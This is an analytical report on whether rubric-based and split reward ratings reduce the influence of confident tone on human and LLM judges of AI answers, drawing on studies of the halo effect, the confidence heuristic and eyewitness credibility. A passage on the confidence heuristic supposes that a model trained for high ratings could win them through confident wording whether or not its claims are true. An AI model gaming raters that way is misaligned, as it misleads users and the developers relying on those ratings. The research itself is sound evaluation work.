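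These raters did have reference material: each question came with Wikipedia passages containing the relevant facts and an answer written by a person. Workers were told to check facts strictly against the passages and, when the passages contradicted a claim, to record which sentence did so. The researchers had chosen 15 workers after reviewing about 70 attempts at a qualification test. The workers spent about six minutes on each answer, far longer than the crowdworkers in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues. In 92% of cases, two workers agreed on whether a sentence contained a factual error. Chance alone would produce agreement of roughly 57%, given that about a third of the sentences used to train the factuality model contained an error.

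The researchers then trained a separate reward model, a program that predicts the human labels, for each group of errors. During training, the language model gained 0.5 for each sentence the factuality model passed and lost 0.5 for each one it failed. Relevance and completeness had weights of 0.3.

Wu and colleagues changed what a model learned by adjusting the reward weights. When they lowered the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2, the share of sentences that passed the factuality check rose from 76% to 86%, and the answers grew nearly 50% longer. When they removed the factuality reward in a separate test, the share fell from 82.5% to 64%. Overall preferences don't allow this control because each choice already combines the rater's priorities.

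The same workers also compared whole answers, and the researchers trained a second model on those preferences. Of its sentences, 78.1% passed the factuality check, against 81.6% for the model trained with separate rewards. That comparison is biased toward separate rewards, because the reward model that scored the sentences had also guided the training. The workers also found fewer factual errors in the answers from the model trained with separate rewards. Overall, they preferred that model's answer in 30.5% of cases and the other's in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. On 200 questions, that is 61 wins to 49, a difference that could easily be chance.

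Specific judgments also seem easier to learn. The completeness model picked the better of two answers 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the model of overall preference. The researchers take this as a sign that overall quality is more ambiguous and subjective. However, they generated the completeness comparisons with a formula based on the workers' corrections, while the preference comparisons were direct human choices. A formula's output is probably easier to predict than a person's choice, whatever the question.

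None of this tests resistance to a confident tone. The training answers that workers labelled all came from one small model trained on the same thousand examples, so they probably varied little in assertiveness. Raters who can see the relevant passages also have less need to rely on tone.

### HealthBench and rubric rewards

HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical chatbots, contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, which Chen and colleagues report were written by 262 physicians. The criteria cover accuracy separately from communication and instruction following, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) explain in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that the LLM judge gives a yes/no verdict on each criterion without seeing its weight, so it can't reduce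 the penalty for a dangerous dose because the answer was kind.

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI used rubrics to train a model. A language model, guided by a reference answer, wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In one version, these labels became weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.

One of their examples asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene. The rubric has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, and its weights add up to 5.3. An answer that named the wrong liquid but satisfied everything else would lose 1.0, or 19% of the reward. This seems lenient for getting the main question wrong, and giving accuracy its own weight doesn't guarantee that the weight will be large. But anyone can see the weight in the rubric and change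 it, which nobody can do with a rater's private priorities.

The best version of the method improved HealthBench scores by up to 31% relative to training on a plain 1-to-10 rating. This result doesn't directly support fixed weights, because the judge in that version read the criteria and their importance labels, then gave one overall rating without using a formula. Removing the labels didn't lower the score, which was 38.8% without them and 37.2% with them. The improvement apparently came from telling the judge what a good answer to that particular question should contain. A fixed list of general criteria, such as whether the response contains correct information, did worse than criteria written for each question. The correctness criterion in that list is close to the question Hosking and colleagues asked their crowdworkers.

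Knowing the right answer also mattered. The table shows scores on 1,000 HealthBench conversations that the researchers had kept out of training. The judge gave one overall rating in all four cases.

| | No rubric | Rubric |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No reference answer | 23.9% | 32.0% |
| Reference answer available | 31.7% | 35.9% |

In the bottom row, the judge saw the reference answer when there was no rubric, and the rubric's author saw it when there was one. Giving the judge a reference answer and no rubric helped about as much as giving it a rubric written without a reference answer. Some of the benefit of rubrics may therefore come from the facts written into them.

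The approach has spread quickly. *Rubrics as Rewards* appeared at the 2026 ICLR conference, and later papers, including *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), cite it. Bansal, Amer and colleagues presented *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) at a conference on AI in finance. *Medmarks* (2026) includes HealthBench in a larger set of medical tests and describes a HealthBench subset whose 34 criteria were validated by several physicians and cover critical behavior such as sending a patient to emergency care.

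### What agreement with experts can establish

Supporters of rubrics say they are more objective because a yes/no criterion leaves less room for personal taste, and they cite agreement with experts as evidence. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1, HealthBench's grader, agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agree with each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics made LLM judges of every size better at choosing a doctor-approved answer over an altered version, with the largest gains for small judges. Pombal and colleagues cite several studies in which rubric-based ratings correlate well with human ones, but found that judges' preference for their own answers can shift HealthBench scores by up to 10 points.

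Rubric scores sometimes agree poorly with true quality rankings. In legal tasks that Chen and colleagues describe, the correlation between the two was only 0.150, compared with 0.908 for direct comparisons of answers.

An LLM judge can agree closely with doctors overall and still be affected by style, because agreement is averaged over all the answers in the test. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 answers, 100 contain a confidently stated error and 100 contain a hedged one. Doctors identify all 200. The judge raises no false alarms and catches 90 of the hedged errors but only 50 of the confident ones. It agrees with the doctors on 94% of the answers, but its detection rate is 40 percentage points lower for confident errors.

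HealthBench's comparison with doctors used ordinary answers, where tone and accuracy vary together in unknown ways. A judge could do well on these and still do badly on answers written to mislead it. Chen and colleagues report this pattern for rubrics in general, which improved judges' accuracy on standard samples but reduced it on adversarial ones.

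## The case that splitting moves the influence into each answer

Giving factual accuracy its own weight helps only to the extent that the factuality rating reflects the facts, and critics of splitting expect it to reflect tone as well. A rater reads the whole answer before replying to any question about it and forms an impression of its quality, which confident wording improves. The rater then answers each question partly by checking and partly from that impression, relying more on the impression where checking is slow. Tone therefore affects each reply, and also the total when the formula adds them up.

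Raters read the same confident sentences whether they answer ten questions or give one score. The argument assumes that they answer specific questions from a general impression, which is disputed. The crowdworkers in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues seem to have done so when they reported more factual errors in answers that came with the wrong request. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) tested for this tendency by showing students one of two interviews with the same instructor. Students who saw him act warmly found his accent, appearance and mannerisms appealing, while those who saw him act coldly found them irritating.

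### A model of the remaining influence

Let $s$ be the style of an answer, with 0 for a hedged version and 1 for an assertive version that makes the same claims. If the assertive version raises a rater's holistic score by $b$ points, that score is

$H = Q + b\,s$

where $Q$ is the score the rater would give the hedged version. The rating on criterion $k$ has the same form:

$x_k = q_k + c_k\,s$

Here $q_k$ is the true quality on that criterion and $c_k$ is the style contamination, the number of points that tone adds. If the weights $v_k$ add up to 1, the combined score is

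$T = (v_1 q_1 + \dots + v_n q_n) + s\,(v_1 c_1 + \dots + v_n c_n)$

The first bracket is the weighted quality that the designer wanted to measure. The second is the effect of style on the total, and dividing it by $b$ gives the remaining influence:

$\text{remaining influence} = (v_1 c_1 + \dots + v_n c_n) / b$

Take a rubric with three criteria and a rater whose holistic score rises by 0.4 points when the tone is assertive:

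| Criterion | Weight | Points added by tone | Effect on the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factuality | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.150 |
| Completeness | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.050 |
| Relevance | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.225 |

The remaining influence is 0.225/0.4, or about 56%. Splitting has removed a little under half of the effect of style.

The weights add up to 1, so the effect on the total is a weighted average of the contaminations, and splitting helps only if that average is below $b$. If tone added 0.7 points to the factuality rating in this example, the effect on the total would be 0.425, and splitting would have made the problem slightly worse.

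The influence of style also depends on the weights. Suppose the designer follows the advice to put accuracy first and raises the weight of factuality to 0.8, leaving 0.1 for each of the other criteria. The remaining influence rises from 56% to 68%, because style affects the factuality rating most. This may often be true in practice, since checking a fact takes longer than noticing that an answer is off topic. But a real one-point difference in factuality now moves the total by 0.8 instead of 0.5, so the effect of style falls from 45% to 34% of the effect of that difference. The designer may reasonably prefer the new weights for this reason.

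A low remaining influence therefore isn't enough to recommend a rubric. A judge that gave almost every answer four out of five on every criterion would score close to 0 on this measure but be useless. Anyone who reports the remaining influence should also report how much the combined score drops when an answer contains a real error.

How much splitting can achieve depends on where $b$ comes from. A rater may like confident prose for its own sake, which adds $a$ points to the holistic score. The rater also has private weights $u_k$ for the criteria, and tone affects the score through each of them:

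$b = a + u_1 c_1 + \dots + u_n c_n$

Splitting removes $a$ and replaces the private weights with the designer's, but it does not directly change the contaminations. If the private weights in the example match the designer's, $a$ is 0.175 and the other 0.225 points remain. For a rater with the same weights but no taste for confident prose, $a$ would be 0 and splitting would remove nothing. The LLM judges that Feuer and colleagues tested in 2024 gave overall verdicts that followed style over their own correctness scores, so $a$ was probably large for them and splitting should remove much more.

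The model adds up the criteria as if they were independent, but in real rubrics they often aren't. Chen and colleagues describe criteria that depend on one another, so that a wrong verdict on one earns credit on another. Suppose a rubric gives one point for naming the right drug and another for its dose. A judge who accepts the wrong drug because the answer names it confidently may also accept the dose, so one missed error counts twice.

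### Why more questions don't cancel the effect

Raters also make random errors unrelated to style, and averaging ratings on more criteria reduces the effect of those errors. If the errors on different criteria are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1 point, the error in an equally weighted average of $n$ ratings has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$ points. But if tone adds 0.2 points to every rating, it adds 0.2 points to the average however many ratings there are.

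The table applies this to two equally good answers that differ in tone. It assumes the random errors follow a normal distribution.

| Number of questions | Spread of random error | Points added by tone | Chance that the assertive answer scores higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.2 | 56% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.2 | 67% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 92% |

Chance determines most comparisons between equally good answers when the rubric has one question, but tone determines nearly all of them when it has a hundred. The longer rubric gives more repeatable scores, so a developer who checked only for consistency would think the ratings had improved.

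Similarly, averaging a judge's repeated scores of the same text reduces random error but not a consistent bias. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLM judges score 977 Brazilian practice essays at least three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was consistent enough to meet a common reliability standard with a single scoring, yet its scores averaged 189 points below the human ones.

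A developer can partly correct a judge that scores everything too low. Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to estimate each judge's average offset, and correcting for it reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. But one offset can't correct for style, because assertive answers need a different adjustment from hedged ones.

Using several judges doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared LLM judges with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no explanation, on 5,003 human-labeled pairs of a text and a criterion. Despite this difference, when a decision model called Jev was most confident and wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. The overlap persisted whether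 the LLM judges read one criterion at a time or the whole rubric together.

Some of those shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels, since good judges would all appear wrong where a label is wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch also didn't vary tone, so their result doesn't show what misled the judges. It is still evidence against assuming that a second judge's mistakes will cancel the first one's.

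### Evidence that criteria run together

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) ran the best-designed older test of whether LLM judges distinguish between criteria, in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (NLG is natural language generation). They altered each of 1,000 summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables in 18 ways, each targeting one quality. For example, spelling mistakes should lower the score for grammar, and a changed fact should lower the score for agreement with the source text. GPT-3.5 then scored the original and altered versions on 11 criteria.

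The table shows how many points the average score dropped after four of the alterations. The last two columns concern the facts: whether the text contradicts its source and whether it adds claims the source doesn't support.

| Change to the text | Grammar | Simplicity | No contradiction | No unsupported claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.30 | 1.22 | 0.48 |
| Uncommon phrases | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
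| Complex sentences | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Conflicting facts | 2.78 | 2.54 | 3.68 | 3.41 |

When a summary contained misspellings, the judge lowered its contradiction score by a third as much as its grammar score, even though misspellings don't make a summary contradict its source. Critics of splitting describe this kind of influence, from the surface of a text to the rating of its content. The influence in the other direction was larger. Conflicting facts lowered a text's grammar score by 2.78 points, three quarters of the drop in its contradiction score, though the sentences were as grammatical as before.

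Hu and colleagues also asked 40 human annotators which criteria each alteration should affect in a sample of the texts. When the annotators had detailed definitions, their judgments matched the researchers' expectations in 94.4% of cases, so people could in principle tell the criteria apart. But deciding which quality a known change affects is easier than rating an unfamiliar text, so this doesn't prove that the annotators could have rated one quality without being influenced by another.

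Telling the judge to consider only the stated criterion improved its scoring slightly and inconsistently, as did more elaborate methods, such as having it list the relevant problems before scoring or review its score afterwards. When the researchers deleted the criterion from the prompt, the judge still penalized bad grammar and contradictions, which suggests that it applied a general standard of quality whatever it was asked to rate. GPT-4 recognized the intended problems better than GPT-3.5 but was worse at ignoring irrelevant ones. Both models are several generations old, so the sizes of these effects may be different for current judges.

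The results are also mixed for the kinds of style relevant to this report. None of the 18 alterations changed how confident a text sounded. Uncommon phrases, the closest match to the long words and technical terms of a complex style, lowered the two factual scores by less than 0.1 points. That fits the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, where complexity had no clear effect on crowdworkers' reports of factual errors. Complex sentences had a larger effect, lowering each factual score by 0.16 points, over a quarter of their effect on simplicity.

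*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) kept the conversations and answers from the medical test HealthBench but used a language model to rewrite each criterion to ask for the opposite. The verdict should then change, but it did so for only 16.8% of one model's answers and 32.2% of another's.

Bagaria and colleagues' result is weak support for the critics. They used a single small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the judge, and its verdict changed in only 37.7% of cases when they replaced an answer written to satisfy the criterion with one written to violate it. A judge that answered from its impression of the text would behave like this, but so would a judge that was poor at the task. The machine-written reversals may also not all have been true opposites.

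In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the term "criteria entanglement" for the general pattern in which judges applying several criteria tend to give similar scores on all of them. They point out that the criteria in a rubric often overlap. Chen and colleagues argue in their survey that every added criterion creates more opportunities for one to interfere with another.

### Correlated scores and correlated qualities

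Correlations between criteria are the most common evidence of entanglement. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) returned to the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark with four LLM judges, the same five criteria and the same instruction not to mix them. In one comparison, the average rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. Rank correlation measures how similarly two sets of scores order the same items, so most pairs gave nearly the same order.

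Feuer and colleagues also had judges score correctness, conciseness and style separately, without seeing the other criteria. The scores changed a great deal, but the ranking of the tested models stayed largely the same. They conclude that scoring everything in one reply didn't cause the problem.

Defenders of splitting can answer that the qualities are correlated among the tested models, which again ranged from OPT-125M to GPT-4. An unbiased judge would rate OPT-125M near the bottom on correctness, completeness and style, whether it scored the criteria together or separately.

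Another result from *When Judgment Becomes Noise* is hard to explain if one impression determines both the criterion scores and the overall verdict, because the scores should then predict the verdict well. Feuer and colleagues tried to predict each judge's verdict from its five criterion scores. The scores explained about 74% of the variation for GPT-4o mini, but no more than 13% for DeepSeek-R1-32B when it gave its verdict without reasoning first. Part of the gap is missing data, because the researchers recorded "no preference" when they couldn't extract a verdict, but this happened in only 13 to 17% of that judge's replies, too few to account for most of the gap.

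Correlations are also a poor way to detect contamination. Suppose two true qualities correlate at 0.70, style varies independently of both, and each standard deviation of assertiveness adds 0.3 standard deviations of quality to both ratings. The correlation between the ratings rises only from 0.70 to 0.72. A researcher would hardly notice the difference, but each standard deviation of assertiveness would still raise any weighted average of the two ratings by the full 0.3. Conversely, a correlation of 0.93 could come from closely related qualities without any contamination.

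Sunkavalli preregistered the audit of essay scoring, recording the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, and tried to separate halo from real differences in quality. Raw correlations between sub-scores were high both for the LLM judges on the Brazilian essays (0.48 to 0.79) and for trained human raters on English ones (0.54 to 0.74). Sunkavalli then used a statistical model to remove the part that essay quality, rater severity and the difficulty of each criterion could explain, and counted the remaining correlation as halo.

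In the preregistered comparison, halo averaged 0.26 for the judges and 0.15 for the human raters, which narrowly met the threshold for concluding that the judges had more. But the judges had scored Portuguese essays under one rubric, and the humans had scored English essays under another. Sunkavalli therefore had 11 of the judges score two sets of the English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and analyzed the judges and humans together.

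| Essay set | LLM judges, median | LLM judges, range | Two trained human raters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The difference reversed in the matched check, where no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human on either set, and most showed less than both humans. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the judges exceed trained raters, but calls the question unresolved. Sunkavalli added the matched check, which wasn't in the registered plan, after seeing a result that went the other way. The measure is also unstable. The same human raters had values of 0.00 to 0.26 when analyzed alone and 0.36 to 0.59 when analyzed with the judges.

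This comparison with people weakens the claim that LLM judges are unusually bad at rating criteria separately. It gives less support to splitting, because people themselves reported fewer factual errors in assertive answers.

The audit also shows that the way a developer splits the rating matters. Asking for five scores in one reply allows each score to influence the next. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found this when GPT models scored summaries on four qualities at once. Earlier scores pulled later ones toward them more than the real relationship between the qualities justified, which made the ratings worse. When Sunkavalli had six cheaper judges score each competency in a separate call, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases for five of the six judges. The judge still reads the whole text in every call, so separate calls can't remove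 an impression that comes from the text. This may account for some of the halo that remained.

Halo and style contamination can occur without each other. A judge might let the quality of an essay's argument raise every sub-score, which would produce halo even if tone had no effect. Another judge might add 0.3 points to its factuality rating for a confident tone and leave the other criteria unchanged. That increase would add nothing to the correlation between criteria, but with the weights and the value of $b$ in the earlier example, 38% of style's influence would remain.

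## The case that confident wording is partly evidence of truth

A rater who can't check every claim has to guess about some of them, and tone might make those guesses more accurate. If speakers sound surer about things they know well, it is reasonable to trust their confident claims more than their hesitant ones. This possibility is a reason to doubt that tone should have no effect on a factuality rating, which advocates and critics of splitting both assume.

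### The confidence heuristic

Psychologists call this rule of thumb the confidence heuristic. Thomas and McFadyen introduced it in 1995 as a theoretical model, and Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) tested it in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*. The model assumes that people express more confidence when they have better information, and that listeners find confident statements more persuasive. Suppose two friends are choosing between two restaurants and only one has heard anything about either. She will probably argue for her choice with more conviction, and her friend does well to defer to her, even if she never explains her reasons. Thomas and McFadyen showed mathematically that the heuristic leads to the best joint decision when both people want the same outcome.

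People's confidence partly follows the strength of their evidence. In a pilot study by Pulford and colleagues, 32 people tried to match a police-style composite to one of nine photographs. When the composite was a good likeness, they chose the right face in 73% of trials and their confidence averaged about 63%. When it was a poor likeness, they were right in 7% of trials and their confidence averaged about 37%. The main experiments put people in pairs and gave one member strong evidence and the other weak evidence. Confidence helped the better-informed member persuade the other. The effect was similar face to face and by instant message, so written words are enough to produce it.

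Grading AI answers is a poor fit for two conditions of the confidence heuristic model. First, speaker and listener must want the same thing. Pulford and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer who says confidently that a car will last another five years. Few customers would believe him because he sounded confident. An AI model trained to earn high ratings may resemble the dealer, because confident wording can earn a high rating whether or not the claim is true. Second, the heuristic works best when people can't easily put their evidence into words, as when they judge whether two faces look alike, whereas a rater can look up a factual claim such as whether hair grows after death.

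Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, arrived at the same term independently. They asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that the estimates matched how often the stocks rose, and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. Confidence made an adviser seem more knowledgeable, and in the third experiment it also affected how many correct judgments the students thought the adviser had made. Confidence therefore changed how the students saw the adviser's record, which goes beyond filling a gap in the evidence.

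Not everyone responds this way. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) found that people who tend to think reflectively see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation is very certain.

### How much a confident tone should count

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which tone should change a rater's belief. Take a speaker who makes 100 claims, of which 70 are true. Before considering tone, the odds that a given claim is true are 70 to 30. When the claim sounds confident, the rule is

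$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \dfrac{\text{share of true claims stated confidently}}{\text{share of false claims stated confidently}}$

The table applies it to three invented speakers, and does the same for hedged claims.

| How well tone tracks accuracy | True claims stated confidently | False claims stated confidently | Chance that a confident claim is true | Chance that a hedged claim is true |
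| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well | 90% | 30% | 88% | 25% |
| Poorly | 90% | 85% | 71% | 61% |
| Not at all | 90% | 90% | 70% | 70% |

A confident tone should raise the rater's belief that a claim is true from 70% to 88% if the speaker's tone tracks accuracy well, but only to 71% if it tracks accuracy poorly. A hedge from a speaker whose tone tracks accuracy poorly is still somewhat informative, because that speaker hedges so rarely.

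Research on eyewitnesses has found both strong and weak links between confidence and accuracy. Wixted and Wells (2017) concluded that when police test a witness's memory properly, the first identification of a suspect is surprisingly accurate if made with high confidence and prone to error if made with low confidence. Smith, Kassin and Ellsworth (1989) cite an older review in which 18 of 31 studies found no significant correlation between confidence and accuracy. How well confidence indicates accuracy therefore depends on the conditions in which someone expresses it.

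Even when tone is informative, a rater who relies on it may not be much use to a developer. Suppose a rater passes every confident claim from the first speaker in the table and fails every hedged one. This rater judges 84 of the 100 claims correctly without checking any of them, but passes all nine confident falsehoods, which are the errors most likely to mislead a user. The developer could also have measured tone without paying a rater, and wanted the factuality rating to provide information that tone doesn't.

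Tone also matters less once a rater has checked a claim. Suppose a search contradicts the first speaker's claim, and searches contradict false claims 20 times as often as true ones. The chance that the claim is true falls from 88% to 26% if it was worded confidently, and from 25% to 2% if it was hedged. In both cases the rater should report an error. So the argument for trusting tone applies to claims that raters haven't checked, and doesn't justify overlooking an error they have found.

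### Confident witnesses who turn out to be wrong

If people trust confidence because they expect it to go with accuracy, they should stop trusting a confident speaker who makes a mistake. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues tested this in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). In the first of their two experiments (described in Jarrett, 2007, *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*), 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admittedly uncertain, and in half the versions had made an error about when a thief left the victim's room. Students found the confident witness more credible when there was no error, but the uncertain witness more credible when there was one.

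In the second experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. They initially believed the confident witness more. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, they found the uncertain witness more credible. Tenney and colleagues concluded that people judge speakers by whether their confidence matches their accuracy, rather than by confidence alone.

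Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested the same idea with a different task and more participants. They asked people to estimate strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders, with advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. Confident advisers stated an average confidence of 95%, and unsure ones 30%. In the first study, 184 people learned the true weight after each of the first five photographs and later rated their adviser's credibility.

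| Adviser | Average credibility rating |
| --- | --- |
| Accurate and confident | 4.00 |
| Accurate but unsure | 3.67 |
| Inaccurate and unsure | 2.84 |
| Inaccurate but confident | 2.23 |

The result changed in a second study, of 377 people, when some participants got no feedback. These participants moved 93% of the way from their own estimate toward the advice when the adviser was confident, compared with 60% when the adviser was unsure. Inaccurate advisers were as persuasive as accurate ones. Following the confident adviser was reasonable, even though it didn't help when the adviser was wrong. If neither adviser has a known record, one who claims 95% certainty deserves more weight than one who claims 30%.

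People who grade AI answers are usually closer to the group without feedback. A rater who sees anonymous answers from several models can't track how accurate each model has been, and may never learn which answers were false. A mistake could make the rater distrust the rest of a confident answer, but only if the rater notices it.

A third group in the second study could buy feedback for one lottery ticket per photograph, when a perfect estimate earned two. People with an unsure adviser bought it an average of 1.58 times out of five, compared with 0.63 times for people with a confident adviser. Raters who check an AI answer also give up time they could spend on the next paid task. Confident wording may therefore lower the detection rate by discouraging raters from looking, even if it doesn't persuade them to ignore evidence. Sah and colleagues varied a stated percentage rather than the tone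 of a text, so this remains a conjecture for AI answers, but it would explain why crowdworkers told to search still missed so much.

Working under pressure may also make people worse at judging calibration. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, Tenney and colleagues compared adults with children aged five and six. According to *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, the study used two witnesses who were each right once and wrong once. One was confident both times, and the other only when right. Adults later believed the second witness, but children and adults who had to do another task at the same time believed the first. A crowdworker who reads two answers and fills in a long checklist in three minutes may be in a similar position to the distracted adults.

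### Whether language models' wording tracks what they know

The argument for trusting tone assumes that a speaker's wording reflects their confidence, and two papers from 2026 test this assumption for language models. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, gave 13 models questions from 11 datasets and told them to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. To estimate a model's internal confidence in a sentence, they sampled more answers to the same question and calculated the share that didn't contradict the sentence. They then averaged this confidence over all the sentences containing a given phrase, such as "I think", and did the same for sentences with no hedge.

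The table shows three of their measures for four of the models. Spread is the standard deviation of confidence between phrases, divided by the average confidence. Ranking consistency is how similarly a model orders the phrases by confidence on different datasets, where 1 means the order is the same. The last column is the correlation, across datasets, between the confidence behind a phrase and the model's accuracy.

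| Model | Spread between phrases | Ranking consistency | Correlation with accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.34 |

The spreads are small. If GPT-5's average confidence were 80%, a spread of 0.16 would mean that its phrases typically differed from that average by about 13 percentage points. The models' confidence in individual sentences varied far more, generally from 0 to 1, so the wording conveyed little of that variation.

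The high ranking consistency of some models mostly reflects the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan removed the sentences without a hedge, ranking consistency fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A rater could therefore learn something from whether such a model hedges, but little from which hedge it uses.

A high correlation with accuracy means that the same phrase goes with high confidence on datasets the model finds easy and with low confidence on hard ones. A reader who learned from easy questions how far to trust "I think" would trust it too much on hard questions. Still, the wording carries some information about correctness. In the two models whose results Liu and Cohan plot by correctness, the phrases used in wrong answers generally went with lower internal confidence than those used in right answers.

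The other paper, *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026), covers models that write out long reasoning before they answer. An LLM judge scored how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1, and its scores on short texts correlated at 0.88 with human ratings. DeepSeek-R1-8B answered 76% of legal questions correctly but only 6% of the questions in HLE, a very hard expert-level test. Its reasoning sounded about equally decisive on both (0.67 and 0.68). QwQ-32B's accuracy fell from 82% on the legal questions to 11% on HLE, while its decisiveness fell only from 0.62 to 0.55.

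These scores describe the reasoning, whereas raters usually grade the final answer. A model can also get many intermediate steps right, and state them confidently, before reaching a wrong conclusion. But the comparison suggests that these models' tone is weakly related to their chance of being right.

Hedges can be uninformative too. Gani and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version that other researchers had trained on long examples of reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, the trained version sounded much less decisive (0.58, down from 0.96), but one measure of its internal confidence was almost unchanged (0.93 against 0.91). The training had added expressions of doubt without a matching loss of internal confidence.

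All of these models are older or smaller than the best current ones, but greater size alone may not help. Within each family that Liu and Cohan tested, larger models used their phrases more consistently but didn't distinguish better between them. For now, the poor tracker in the Bayesian table seems to describe language models better than the good one does. Raters therefore have some reason to doubt hedged claims, but very little reason to check confident ones less carefully.

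In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, a hidden instruction set the tone, so the tone couldn't indicate how likely the model was to be right. The assertive answers were, if anything, less accurate. The crowdworkers may have applied a rule that is sensible for human speakers but didn't suit this source.

### Why long words need not work like a confident tone

*Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) describes three experiments in which readers judged writers to be less intelligent when their text was made more complex. Most undergraduates nevertheless admit to choosing complicated words to appear more intelligent, according to the same paper.

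Business Insider's *Science says using big words to sound sophisticated makes you seem less* describes one of the experiments. The researchers made a simpler version of a sociology dissertation's abstract by replacing every word of nine or more letters with the second-shortest alternative in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. They asked 35 Stanford undergraduates to rate the author's intelligence and the difficulty of the text.

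The proposed explanation is processing fluency. As CM Law Library Blog's *Using Legalese Can Make Your Readers Think You’re Less Intelligent* (2013) summarizes it, readers find simple text easier to take in, and that ease gives them a better impression of the text and its author. If the same effect applies to ratings of accuracy, simple answers would get undeserved credit that complex answers would not.

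However, judged intelligence differs from judged accuracy, and needlessly long words differ from technical terms that a subject requires. Raters might mark a complex AI answer down because it is unpleasant to read, but also mark it up because its claims are harder to check. These effects might roughly cancel, or neither might exist. Either possibility would fit the lack of a clear effect of complexity on the crowdworkers' error reports. Either way, evidence that assertiveness misleads raters doesn't show that complexity does, so researchers have to measure the effects of assertiveness and complexity separately.

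### When a hedged falsehood counts as an error

A rater who reports fewer errors in hedged answers may be reading them correctly, because some hedges weaken the claim itself. Whether "hair may grow after death" is false depends on how the rater reads "may". The word can mean that something sometimes happens, as in "this drug may cause headaches". Read that way, the sentence about hair is false, because hair never grows after death. But "may" can also express the writer's doubt, in which case the sentence may be an honest report of what the writer knows.

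Raters could ignore expressions of doubt and judge only the claim that remains. A hedged falsehood would then count as a full error, and adding "I think" couldn't change the rating. But a model would get no credit for appropriate caution. Software that drops hedges when it extracts claims from an answer would apply this rule unintentionally.

The opposite rule is to judge the sentence as written. This accounts for the difference in meaning, but a model could then avoid nearly all errors by adding "may" to every claim. A developer who used this rule as a reward would encourage noncommittal answers.

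A scoring rule offers a way between them by making the penalty depend on the stated confidence. *The Credence Calibration Game, by CFAR*, which describes a training exercise for people, uses a logarithmic one:

$\text{points} = 100 \times \log_2 (p / 0.5)$

Here $p$ is the probability that the speaker gave to whatever turned out to be true. Someone who is 80% sure gains 68 points if right and loses 132 if wrong. The table covers other levels of confidence for a speaker who is right 80% of the time.

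| Stated confidence | Points if right | Points if wrong | Average points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 26 | −32 | 15 |
| 80% | 68 | −132 | 28 |
| 99% | 99 | −564 | −34 |

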